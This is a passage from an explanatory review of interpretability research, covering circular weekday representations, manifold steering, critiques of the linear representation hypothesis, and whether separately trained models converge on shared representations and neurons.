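Engels and colleagues took SAEs for GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B and grouped the dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions. They then rebuilt activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes. In one GPT-2 group, the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order. Months and the years of the 20th century formed circles too.

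A two-dimensional plot can show either a true two-dimensional representation or two separate concepts plotted together, so they needed a way to tell these apart. They call a representation reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or parts that never occur together, like breeds of dog. Real data never meets this definition exactly, so they scored how close each of 1,000 groups was to being reducible. Ranked from least to most reducible, the three circles came 9th, 15th and 28th.

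To test whether models use the circle, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, and Llama answered 29. The researchers trained a pair of linear probes to output the cosine and sine of the day's angle on the circle. They then moved the activation to a different day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this pushed the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as swapping in the whole activation from another prompt. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it.

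Some arithmetic shows why a circle causes trouble for methods based on directions. Put the seven days on a circle of radius 1, evenly spaced at 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees:

Monday = (1, 0), Tuesday = (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday = (−0.22, 0.97), Thursday = (−0.90, 0.43)

Monday and Thursday are three steps, or about 154 degrees, apart on the circle. The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.05, 0.22), which is 0.22 from the centre and doesn't coincide with any day. Its dot product is 0.20 with Tuesday's or Wednesday's vector and 0.05 with Monday's or Thursday's, compared with 1 for a day's vector with itself. Steering halfway from Monday to Thursday therefore leaves an activation that hardly represents any day.

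Steering the whole way from Monday does reach Thursday, but the same vector doesn't work from other days. Thursday minus Monday is (−1.90, 0.43). Adding this to Tuesday should give Friday, but it gives (−1.28, 1.22), which lies well outside the circle and is closer in angle to Thursday than to Friday. Moving three days forward is a rotation, and adding a fixed vector can't do that for all seven days.

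Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, observed this problem in Llama 3.1 8B. They moved activations at layer 28 from one day to another, either in a straight line or along a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days. The most probable answer passed through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line. In some tasks, unrelated words became more likely than any expected answer near the midpoint. The total deviation from the outputs the model produces without steering was 0.93 for straight lines and 0.34 for curves, and the ratio was similar for months, letters and ages.

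### Spokes or a ring

A smooth curve through seven points doesn't show that the model uses the positions between them. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that it does, because phrases like "very late on Monday" moved Mistral's activation slightly towards Tuesday. But *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL and found something closer to seven separate states.

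In their main results, from Llama, neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, so the even spacing described above is only approximate. Adding a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, and irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" moved it about as far. They also had the model predict the hour of an event and moved the day's activation halfway towards its neighbour, which changed the predicted time by about a minute. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day outside that plane.

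Prompts that left the day uncertain didn't produce activations in the gaps either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved towards the centre but stayed close to the line between the centre and one of the two days. When the prompt favoured neither day, the activation was 21–27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain.

The choice of layer explains much of the apparent conflict between these results and the smooth steering in the earlier experiment. Layer 28 is close to the output, where a gradual change in the activation gives a gradual change in the answer. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, the outputs changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. Part of this pattern comes from the model's scores for the weekday names. Weekdays are also discrete, so colours or temperatures may well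 behave differently.

### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama-3.1-8B adds ordinary numbers, even though rotation is the obvious way to calculate with a circle. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

The evidence comes from swapping activations between prompts at layer 18. Moving the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Moving it from a question about months into an addition prompt produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never produced a month. At the end of the prompt, probes couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined its inputs.

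This doesn't contradict the earlier interventions on the circle, which changed the activation at the day's own token. The model can get the starting day from the circle there even if it then adds numbers. It also doesn't support the strong form, because the sum itself lies on several circles. Llama represents the sum by its position in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 14, those positions are 0, 4, 4, 14, 14 and 14. A cycle of 2 fits on a line, but each longer cycle needs a plane.

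### Beliefs, line lengths and onions

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a quantity that varies continuously, unlike weekdays, which have only seven values. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution, so its activations must carry an estimate of the mean and the spread.

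As the mean went from 300 to 700 with the spread held at 100, the activations traced a curve. Probes distinguished nine values of the mean with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked only for nearby means and got worse further along the curve. Linear probes can therefore read the mean easily at any one place on the curve, although no single direction represents it along the whole curve.

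The same problem appeared in steering. The researchers tried to move the model's predicted mean from 300 to 500 by going halfway along the straight line to 700. The mean moved as intended, but the spread became much too large, an error that checking only the mean would have missed. When they followed the curve, the spread stayed close to 100.

Sarfati and colleagues also cite Anthropic's 2025 study of a counting task, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, in which the model represents the length of the current line of text along a curve. Unlike the weekday circle, this curve doesn't form a loop, because line lengths don't repeat in a cycle.

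Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time into a single state, provide a different kind of counterexample. According to Lee and colleagues, Csordás and colleagues showed in 2024 that GRUs, a common type of recurrent network, represent a token's position in concentric layers, using the size of a vector rather than its direction. For example, a network might store the first token at strength 1 and the second at strength 0.1, using the same perpendicular unit vectors a and b for the tokens A and B in both positions. The sequence "A, B" becomes a + 0.1b, and "B, A" becomes b + 0.1a. Projecting the state onto a gives 0.1 or 1.1 when A is second, and 0 or 1 when it isn't. No threshold separates the two cases, so a linear probe can't tell whether A is second, although the state contains that information.

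### Building a curve from straight pieces

A defender of linearity can reply that a circle still fits the formula for adding up concepts. The activation for a day at angle θ is

h = cos θ × a + sin θ × b

where a and b are fixed, perpendicular vectors. The unusual part is that the two strengths depend on each other, since their squares always add up to 1. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, make the general point that linear features can form curved structures if their strengths are strongly correlated. Engels and colleagues accept this much, and describe their circles as linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace.

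The dispute is therefore mostly about what the smallest meaningful unit is. In the example, the plane is a better unit than either of its axes, because a researcher who studied only direction a couldn't tell Thursday from Friday, which both have a strength of −0.90 along it.

The seven spokes offer a better argument for the linear hypothesis. If each day has its own direction, and doubt about the day lowers the strength along it, then the days are seven ordinary linear features that happen to share a plane. They would also be nearly reducible, because a single mention of a day rarely means two days at once. Sharing a plane causes a lot of interference, since the dot product of the Monday and Tuesday vectors is 0.62, but this matters less when only one day is present. The linear hypothesis doesn't predict that the directions come in calendar order, though correlations in the training data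 could produce that order.

This defence works less well for the curve of means, which would need a new vector for each small range of values. Enough vectors can approximate any curve, so a hypothesis that allows this rules out little.

Mackey and colleagues propose a test that separates linear concepts from curved ones. If a concept lies along a ray from the origin, strengthening it slightly moves the activation along that ray, so the activation can vary in the direction it points. On a circle centred on the origin, the activation can vary only at right angles to itself. Monday is at (1, 0), for instance, and a small step round the circle goes in the direction (0, 1). The researchers estimate the directions in which an activation can vary, then split the activation into a part along those directions and a remainder. The first part should hold the linear concepts, and the remainder should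 hold most of the curved ones.

They checked this on a small network trained both to add numbers modulo 53, which it does using circles, and to reproduce a list of eight values, most of them zero. Keeping only the first part of the activation preserved the list but reduced accuracy on addition to chance, while keeping only the remainder preserved addition but made the list much less accurate. In three open language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the first part contained most of what could be read with the J-lens, except on tasks known to involve curves.

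This is decent evidence that concepts close to words are represented mostly linearly. But the J-lens is a linear method for finding words, so it was likely to favour the linear part. The researchers also describe the split as a heuristic, because some curved shapes don't end up in the remainder.

### Three proposed replacements

The most modest replacement keeps the sum and changes what goes into it. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write an activation as

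x = m₁ + m₂ + … , with only a few terms present at a time

where each term is a point on its own manifold, such as a circle, a curve or a curved sheet. If every manifold is a ray, this is the ordinary linear formula. They adopt it as a model to reason with and don't claim that networks obey it. It also leaves open which quantities belong on the same manifold. In the experiment with number lists, Sarfati and colleagues couldn't reconstruct the activations for all combinations of mean and spread by adding a curve for the mean to a curve for the spread. The two would have to share a single curved sheet.

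Another proposal, from Fel and colleagues' 2025 study of the image model DINO, represents concepts as convex regions, which are shapes without dents or holes. Each region consists of all the weighted averages of a few landmark points, and an activation is a sum of points from several regions. A picture halfway between two landmarks would then lie on the straight line between them. The weekdays don't seem to work this way. If they did, a prompt that made Monday and Thursday equally likely should produce an activation at the midpoint between them, 0.22 of the radius from the center of the weekday circle. Gupta and colleagues instead found that activations gathered near one day or the other, even for days three steps apart.

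The third proposal deals with order. Adding up the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" gives the same result for "dogs chase cats". McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, suggest that networks combine each word, or filler, with a role such as subject or object. They use a structure from cognitive science called a tensor product representation:

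h = W (f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here f is a filler's vector and r is a role's vector. The product f ⊗ r is a table of every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r, and W and b turn the summed tables into an activation. Let cats be (1, 0) and dogs (0, 1), and let subject be (1, 0) and object (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences give

cats chase dogs: [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 1]

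dogs chase cats: [0 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 0] = [0 1; 1 0]

The sums now differ. Multiplying the table by the subject's vector gives the subject, which is (1, 0), or cats, for the first sentence and (0, 1), or dogs, for the second.

McCoy and colleagues tested this by training such a formula to approximate a network's activations, then running the rest of the network on the approximations. The behaviour changed little in small networks that manipulate lists and in seven language models. They could also edit the structure. After they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if its input had described a clever lawyer.

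Under the linear hypothesis, a model could represent word order by using separate vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object". But 10,000 nouns in 20 roles would need 200,000 vectors, compared with 10,020 if nouns and roles were stored separately. The formula also worked for words in roles where they had never appeared during the fitting, such as "scientist" as the subject, which a list of unrelated vectors wouldn't allow. However, the researchers have to propose the roles themselves, and they chose tasks, such as logic and code, where this kind of structure was likely.

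### Five views of the same circle

The five candidate units can be compared on one object, the weekday circle. Only some of the comparison comes from experiments, and the rest follows from how each unit works.

| Unit | What it returns | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Neurons that respond at regular intervals | Measured, but for sums in calendar arithmetic |
| Directions | A Monday probe that also responds to Sunday and Tuesday | Inferred from the evenly spaced circle |
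| SAE features | Several features, each active for part of the circle | Measured in Llama-3.1-8B |
| Parameter components | At least two components that together read the plane | Inferred |
| Activation reader | A phrase such as "Wednesday" or "a day of the week" | Inferred |

Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama that account for most of that layer's contribution to addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each cycle length. A group with a cycle of 10, for example, responds alike to 06:00 and 16:00. Someone who read only the texts that activate such a neuron might find June, six in the morning and four in the afternoon, and call it polysemantic, even though its role in the calculation is quite simple. These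 neurons track the sum, not the day of the week, so they don't show whether other neurons have a preferred day.

On the evenly spaced circle, a probe that uses Monday's vector gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. A threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from every other day. The graded scores for the other days are the only sign that the days form a circle, and a researcher who converted the scores to yes-or-no answers would lose it. The circular probe recovers the whole shape, but a researcher would have to suspect a circle already to try it.

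Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The SAEs represented the circle of days with features that each responded to particular days. They used more features than necessary, since an SAE could in principle represent every point on a circle with the same few vectors that span its plane. On a curve for calendar years, some features responded to years with a particular last digit, while others indicated the decade. Together, the features contain all the information, but no single feature shows that the days form a cycle. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that splitting curves across features in this way could be one reason why SAEs with different seeds learn different features.

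It is also hard to tell which features belong together. Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping vectors with similar directions, but this method failed to separate the three known manifolds on which Bhalla and colleagues tried it. It worked better to group features by whether they tend to be active together or separately, after controlling for all the others. Separate activity can show that features belong together because features for different parts of the same curve tend not to be active at once. This second method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text that the researchers hadn't looked for.

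A rank-one weight component reads only one direction, so it can detect position along only one axis. A mechanism that uses the whole circle of days would need at least two such components. An activation reader would probably name the day correctly. To reconstruct the activation well from that description, the reconstructor would have to place "Wednesday" between "Tuesday" and "Thursday", but a person reading the word would learn nothing about that arrangement.

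### When any algorithm fits any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows why allowing nonlinear explanations is risky, even if networks store some things along curves.

Their argument concerns causal abstraction, a standard way of testing whether a network implements an algorithm. Researchers choose a map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. They then replace one variable with its value from another input, translate the result back into an activation and let the network finish running. The test succeeds if the network's answer matches the algorithm's answer after the same replacement. Most studies allow only linear maps, but the definition doesn't require that.

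Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map is unrestricted, any network matches any algorithm under fairly mild conditions. The main conditions are that different inputs give different activations and that the rest of the network can produce every possible output. Roughly speaking, a powerful enough map can identify the input from its activation and compute the algorithm's variables itself. After the replacement, it can produce an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The map then does all the computation that the researcher credits to the network.

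They also showed this in practice with the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". With nonlinear maps, untrained language models with random weights scored 100% on the test of whether a model implements an algorithm that solves this task. Small trained models that couldn't do the task could also match the algorithm.

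For the calendar questions, the theorem implies that an unrestricted map could probably match Llama to an algorithm that rotates a circle just as well as to one that adds numbers. Feucht and colleagues could learn from their swaps because they looked only for linear subspaces of at most 16 dimensions. Linearity is therefore both a claim about how networks store information and a limit on how much computation the map used to explain a network can add.

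This limit excludes anything a network stores nonlinearly, but nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity to allow instead. The limit doesn't guarantee a unique answer either, since other work has found that several algorithms can fit the same network. One result suggests a partial solution. As the language models trained, simpler maps became sufficient for a perfect score, so how simple a map can be may be more informative about a network than whether some map exists. By that standard, a smooth curve through seven averages is a fairly cautious departure from linearity, unlike an activation reader with billions of parameters.

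### A family of hypotheses

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that much of the disagreement comes from treating several claims as one. A steering vector is a displacement between activations, while a probe measures them. An SAE assumes that each activation is a sum of many vectors, and the weekday circle requires a flat subspace. These claims differ in which changes to the activations leave the representation the same.

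In the example with cats and happiness, the representation vectors were (1, 0) for cat and (0.6, 0.8) for happy, and the cat probe was (1, −0.75). Suppose we double the second coordinate of every activation and halve the weights that read it. The later layers receive the same information as before. The vector for happy becomes (0.6, 1.6), but the probe has to become (1, −0.375) to keep giving 1 for cat and 0 for happy. Representation vectors and probes thus change in opposite ways, although the researcher's code stores both as lists of numbers. The cosine similarity between cat and happy also falls from 0.6 to 0.35. How similar the two concepts are therefore depends on whether we count the stretched activations as the same representation.

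A group, in the mathematical sense, is a set of such changes that can be combined and undone. Yao and colleagues compare three groups. The largest includes any reversible stretching, rotation or shift, and preserves straight lines and the number of dimensions. A smaller one includes only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling, so it also preserves angles. The smallest also excludes scaling, so it preserves lengths as well. The more changes a researcher treats as irrelevant, the fewer properties they can attribute to the representation.

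Stretching turns the weekday circle into an ellipse, so the claim that Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart holds only if angles are meaningful. Their midpoint still lies 0.22 of the way from the centre to the curve, because stretching doesn't change the ratio of two lengths along the same line. The problem with steering halfway between them therefore remains even if the circle is not perfect.

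The architecture determines part of the choice. Inside an attention head, we can stretch all the queries along one direction and shrink the keys along it to match without changing what the model does. This changes the angles between keys, so those angles are not evidence about the model's function. The change doesn't affect the residual stream, so it doesn't rule out comparing angles there.

Even a single study can switch between members of the family. In their work on the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues added a vector to activations, which depends on the vector's length, and also projected it out, which depends only on its direction. Both interventions worked, but Yao and colleagues point out that they support slightly different claims. Their argument is conceptual and doesn't show that any particular finding is wrong. It explains how the weekday circle can refute the claim that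 every concept is a single direction and still be compatible with the claim that concepts occupy flat subspaces. Researchers face the same choice when they compare two separately trained models, because they must first decide which differences between the activations to ignore.

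## Whether different models converge, and on what

Interpretability would take much less work if separately trained models ended up with the same internal structure, because researchers could label the parts of one model and reuse the labels on the next. The best-known claim of this kind is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024 that networks become more alike internally as they become more capable, even if they differ in architecture, training objective and type of data, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality.

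Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures. Vision models processed the pictures and language models processed the captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures. The strength of this evidence depends on how one compares two arrangements.

### Two measures of similarity

To compare two models, researchers give both the same inputs, or paired ones, and look at how each model arranges them in its activation space. Comparing the activations entry by entry doesn't work, because the vectors can have different lengths and their axes may be arbitrary.

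One measure is nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input i, find the k inputs with the closest activations in model A, do the same in model B, and count how many are in both sets:

overlap = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Huh and colleagues used k = 10. A score of 1 means every input has the same ten neighbours in both models. Unrelated models would score k / (n − 1) on average, where n is the number of inputs. For 1,024 pairs, that is about 0.01.

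The other measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Subtract each model's average activation, then fill in a table K with the dot product of every pair of inputs. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖), summed over all i and j

CKA is a global measure because it counts distant pairs as well as close ones, whereas neighbour overlap is local. CKA also depends on the size of the similarities. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that changing all distances without changing their order can lower CKA, even though every point keeps the same neighbours.

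### Identical scores without a shared neuron

Neither measure depends on the axes. Suppose models A and B each have two neurons, and B's activations are A's rotated by 45 degrees.

| Text about | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| A cat | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| A dog | (−1, 0) | (−0.71, −0.71) |
| Something happy | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Something sad | (0, −1) | (0.71, −0.71) |

The dot product of any two texts is the same in both models. For cat and dog it is −1, and for cat and happy it is 0. The two tables are therefore identical, so CKA is exactly 1. Neighbour overlap is also 1 with k = 2.

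Yet the models' neurons don't match. In model A, one neuron separates cats from dogs and the other separates happy from sad. In model B, the first neuron is positive for cats and for sad texts, and the second is positive for cats and for happy texts. Each of B's neurons has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with each of A's, so none has a clear counterpart. An auditor would probably find A's neurons easy to describe and call B's polysemantic.

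The same holds in any number of dimensions. If X has one row per input and R is a rotation, the rotated activations are XR, and their table of dot products is

XR(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

because a rotation multiplied by its transpose is the identity. A high score is evidence that two models arrange their inputs alike, but it supports no particular set of units. Ignoring rotations is reasonable for the residual stream, but for neurons the rotation is the very thing a researcher wants to know about.

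CKA can also be too strict. Doubling the second coordinate of every activation in model A doesn't change the model's output if the next layer halves the matching weights, but the CKA between the old and new activations is only 0.86. Shi and colleagues prove that this happens in linear autoencoders, which compress and rebuild data with two matrices. Two runs with different starting weights can reach equivalent solutions and almost certainly have a CKA below 1. More data doesn't raise the CKA to 1, but weight decay, a penalty on large weights, does.

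### How much of the score is chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models get higher similarity scores partly by chance. One reason is width. A formula in "From Plato to Aristotle" implies that two unrelated sets of random numbers have an expected CKA of roughly d / (n + d), where n is the number of inputs and d is the length of each activation. With 1,024 inputs and activations of length 8,192, the widest case in the comparison, that is 0.89. Real activations vary along far fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but it still tends to rise with width. The other reason is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, so deeper models have more chances to get a high one.

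To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing of pictures and captions many times and recompute the score. They take the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and calibrate the real score as

(score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ

If the reported score is the best of all layer pairs, they also take the best of all pairs in each shuffle.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry or even on the distances between close neighbours. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

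Shi and colleagues reply that the calibration itself can remove global convergence. The chance level of CKA varies between layers and is highest where activations vary along the most directions. Those layers tend to set the threshold for the best layer pair, even if the best real score comes from another pair. For example, if a small model's best score is 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, and a larger model's is 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30, the calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.29, so the larger model looks less aligned. If the threshold calculated for the larger model's best pair alone were 0.10, its calibrated score would be 0.44.

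In the LLaMA-1 family, calibrating the best layer pair changed the trend with model size from rising (0.68) to falling (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the language model, calibration didn't change the trend's direction. The exact figures mean little because LLaMA-1 came in only four sizes, but the mechanism doesn't depend on that family, so it is still unclear whether models converge globally.

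### Neighbours, trees and distances

Gröger and colleagues contrast local with global similarity. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that the measures used for this contrast also differ in another way, because neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are related, while CKA also depends on how strongly they are related. To separate these two differences, You and colleagues used a global measure that depends only on which inputs are related. They found each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs, and counted how many links two models' trees share.

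Tree overlap survived calibration and generally grew with capability. Agreement weakened when the shared links also had to have similar lengths, and the same happened with neighbours. The paper concludes that models converge on structure more than on geometry. Its stricter tests are very demanding, though. At the middle setting, a link whose length differs by 1% between the models counts for only 37% of a full match.

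The trees may also be less global than they appear. Shi and colleagues prove that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In their vision and language models, these links made up about 88% of those shared between trees, so tree overlap mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap with k = 1. The remaining shared links were more common than chance would predict but had no established trend with model size.

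Even the agreement on neighbours depends on the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) extends the comparison from 1,024 pairs to a million and finds that the trend with language-model ability becomes much weaker. But ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 inputs and only 0.001% of a million, so the larger test requires much finer agreement. Shi and colleagues found that overlap stays nearly stable if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the number of inputs. This suggests that vision and language models place roughly the same things near each other, but differ on which of a thousand similar pictures is the closest match.

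That coarse agreement seems robust. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that it appears in the later layers and that the trend with performance continues in newer language models, provided the captions are informative enough. Separately trained vision and language models can match the alignment of models trained to connect the two, but they align far less than two models of the same modality do.

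### Similar encodings, different answers

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) concludes that the 16 language models it compared share a way of encoding inputs but not a way of reasoning about them. The models had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and were tested on 800 problems in science, mathematics, common sense and truthfulness. The study split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830), but the reverse was true in mathematics.

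The evidence supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. All the activations come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The later layers at that token help predict the next word, and the models have different vocabularies. The paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, so the size of the drop depends heavily on which layers one includes.

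Usama and Chang also tested whether shared information about correctness affects the models' answers. A probe trained on one model was right 66% of the time about whether another model would answer correctly, only slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%). Removing the directions that best predicted correctness changed 1.5% to 5.5% of answers, so here too, information that a probe could decode had little effect on the answers.

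The comparison with untrained networks is a bigger problem for the Platonic hypothesis. Models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Neighbour overlap gave the same ranking, 0.592 against 0.435. Unrelated models would score below 0.01 on that measure, so chance can't explain the similarity. Random transformers all receive the same text and mix its tokens in similar ways, so their activations plausibly reflect which texts resemble each other even without training. Some of the similarity between trained language models may therefore come from their shared architecture. This effect can't explain why image models given pictures agree with language models given the captions, because those models have no input in common.

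Shared training data may also lead models to converge. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) found in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that models agree more about the neighbours of common words than of rare ones. Agreement fell roughly in step with the rise in 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency. The error of an average grows in the same way as the number of samples shrinks. Pairs of models also agreed more when both had trained on more data.

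Bangachev and colleagues explain this with a version of the linear representation hypothesis in which each object has the same short list of attributes in every model. Only the vectors, strengths and noise differ, and the noise shrinks with more data. This would explain why capable models agree on neighbours but not on exact distances. As evidence, they trained SAEs on 30 sets of representations and found that the features usually agreed better across models than the original activations did, especially between pictures and text. But models trained on overlapping web pages would also learn the same common words well, so the frequency effect doesn't show whether the shared list comes from the world or from the data.

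A similarity score alone can't settle that question. Landau and Keren (2026) make this point in *The Concept of Representation in ML* with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a system enters the same internal state when it sees a dog and when it sees a horse in poor light. The correlation alone doesn't determine whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or represents "a dog, or a horse in poor light" and is always right. Two models can share the state, including its errors. In Usama and Chang's data, CKA was higher when both models in a pair were wrong (0.959) than when both were right (0.897). Landau and Keren suggest looking at what later parts of the network do with a state, which similarity scores don't measure.

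### Neurons that recur

To find out whether units recur across models, researchers have to match the units themselves. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that early attempts to match neurons directly had limited success. Gurnee and colleagues then reported in 2024 that GPT-2 models trained from different seeds share some interpretable neurons.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended this to different model families, using models with up to about 30 billion parameters. They ran pairs of models on the same 10 million tokens and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. They call two neurons Rosetta neurons if each is the other's most highly correlated partner.

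Larger models had more matches, but the number of matches grew only as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. The total rose about 50-fold from the smallest models to the largest, from 40,000 to 2 million neurons. At that rate, the number of matches would rise 7- to 15-fold, and their share of all neurons would fall to between a seventh and a third of its value in the smallest models.

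Untrained networks had few matches. This makes the matches between trained networks more impressive, since architecture alone doesn't produce them. Usama and Chang found that untrained networks have a high CKA. Although the two studies used different models, their results together are what we would expect from the rotation argument, since networks can arrange their inputs alike without having the same neurons.

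The matching rule pairs each neuron with a single counterpart, so it misses a concept that one model represents with one neuron and another model with three. It also has no minimum correlation, so it could pair up the rotated neurons from the cat and dog example, with a correlation of 0.71, although none of them does the same job as its match.

Some of the matched neurons are very specific. Dravid and colleagues used one to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection of code in several languages, with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. A neuron without a match that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09. These are single examples, but in larger models the output vectors of matched neurons also favoured a small set of tokens more strongly, while those of the other neurons showed no such preference.

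Dravid and colleagues infer that scaling separates neurons into a selective, shared group and a larger polysemantic group. The evidence for the second group is weaker. A neuron's output vector can represent a single concept without being close to any word. Two gated neurons may also share one pole but differ in the other, which would lower their correlation even though half of each neuron has a counterpart. The result therefore doesn't refute Cammarata's estimate that most neuron poles in a large model have one main function. Many neurons could be easy to describe but exist in only one model.

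### One dictionary for several models

Matching SAE features across models is hard because even two SAEs trained on the same model differ in many of their features. "Universal Neurons in GPT-2" nevertheless cites work by Lan and colleagues that found significant agreement between features from different models. Bangachev and colleagues looked for the one-to-one pairing of features in two dictionaries that gives the highest overall correlation. That correlation was thousands of standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the inputs. This shows that the dictionaries are related, but not that any particular feature has a close counterpart.

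*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trains one dictionary on four models at once, so there is no need to match entries between separate dictionaries afterwards. The models come from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families and have about a billion parameters each. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share the same entries, so entry 500 should stand for the same thing in every model. The models read the same text but split it into different tokens, so the method compares them only where all the token boundaries line up.

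For each stretch of text, the method scales the four encoders' outputs to the same length, adds them up and keeps the 128 largest entries for all four models. Half the time, it selects the entries using only one randomly chosen model's output, so that researchers can later use the dictionary with a single model. The method trains each model's entries to reconstruct its own activations and those of the other three.

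The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. When entries were selected separately for each model, about 59 of the 128 were the same across all four. The strengths of a typical entry had a correlation of 0.785 between models, 1.8 times the correlation for separate SAEs matched afterwards.

Labels also carried over fairly well. Ognev and colleagues took descriptions that were clear for at least one model and scored them on all four. The average clarity was 0.85, but only about 17% of entries had such a description. The entries' effects on the output carried over less well, with an average correlation of only 0.48 between models' scores. A researcher could therefore start from another model's label, but would have to repeat the interventions.

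Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that much of this agreement is a product of the training. In what they consider a stronger test, they froze the dictionary and attached a new model by training only that model's encoder and decoder. For Qwen3.5-2B, which has a different architecture, the frozen dictionary explained 97% as much of the variance as the model's own SAE. But the new encoder still learns to pick the entries that the original models picked, so the result doesn't show whether the new model uses the information in the same pieces.

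*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) first gives each model a pair of adapters that translate its activations into a common space and back, then trains an ordinary SAE in that space. On the same inputs, two models typically shared about 24 of their 32 active features. The overlap was just as high for OLMo, which was added after the SAE was trained. One feature responded to words for nationalities in every model shown. The adapters do the matching, so the result depends on the assumption that they translate existing concepts without adding structure of their own.

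### Translation without a dictionary

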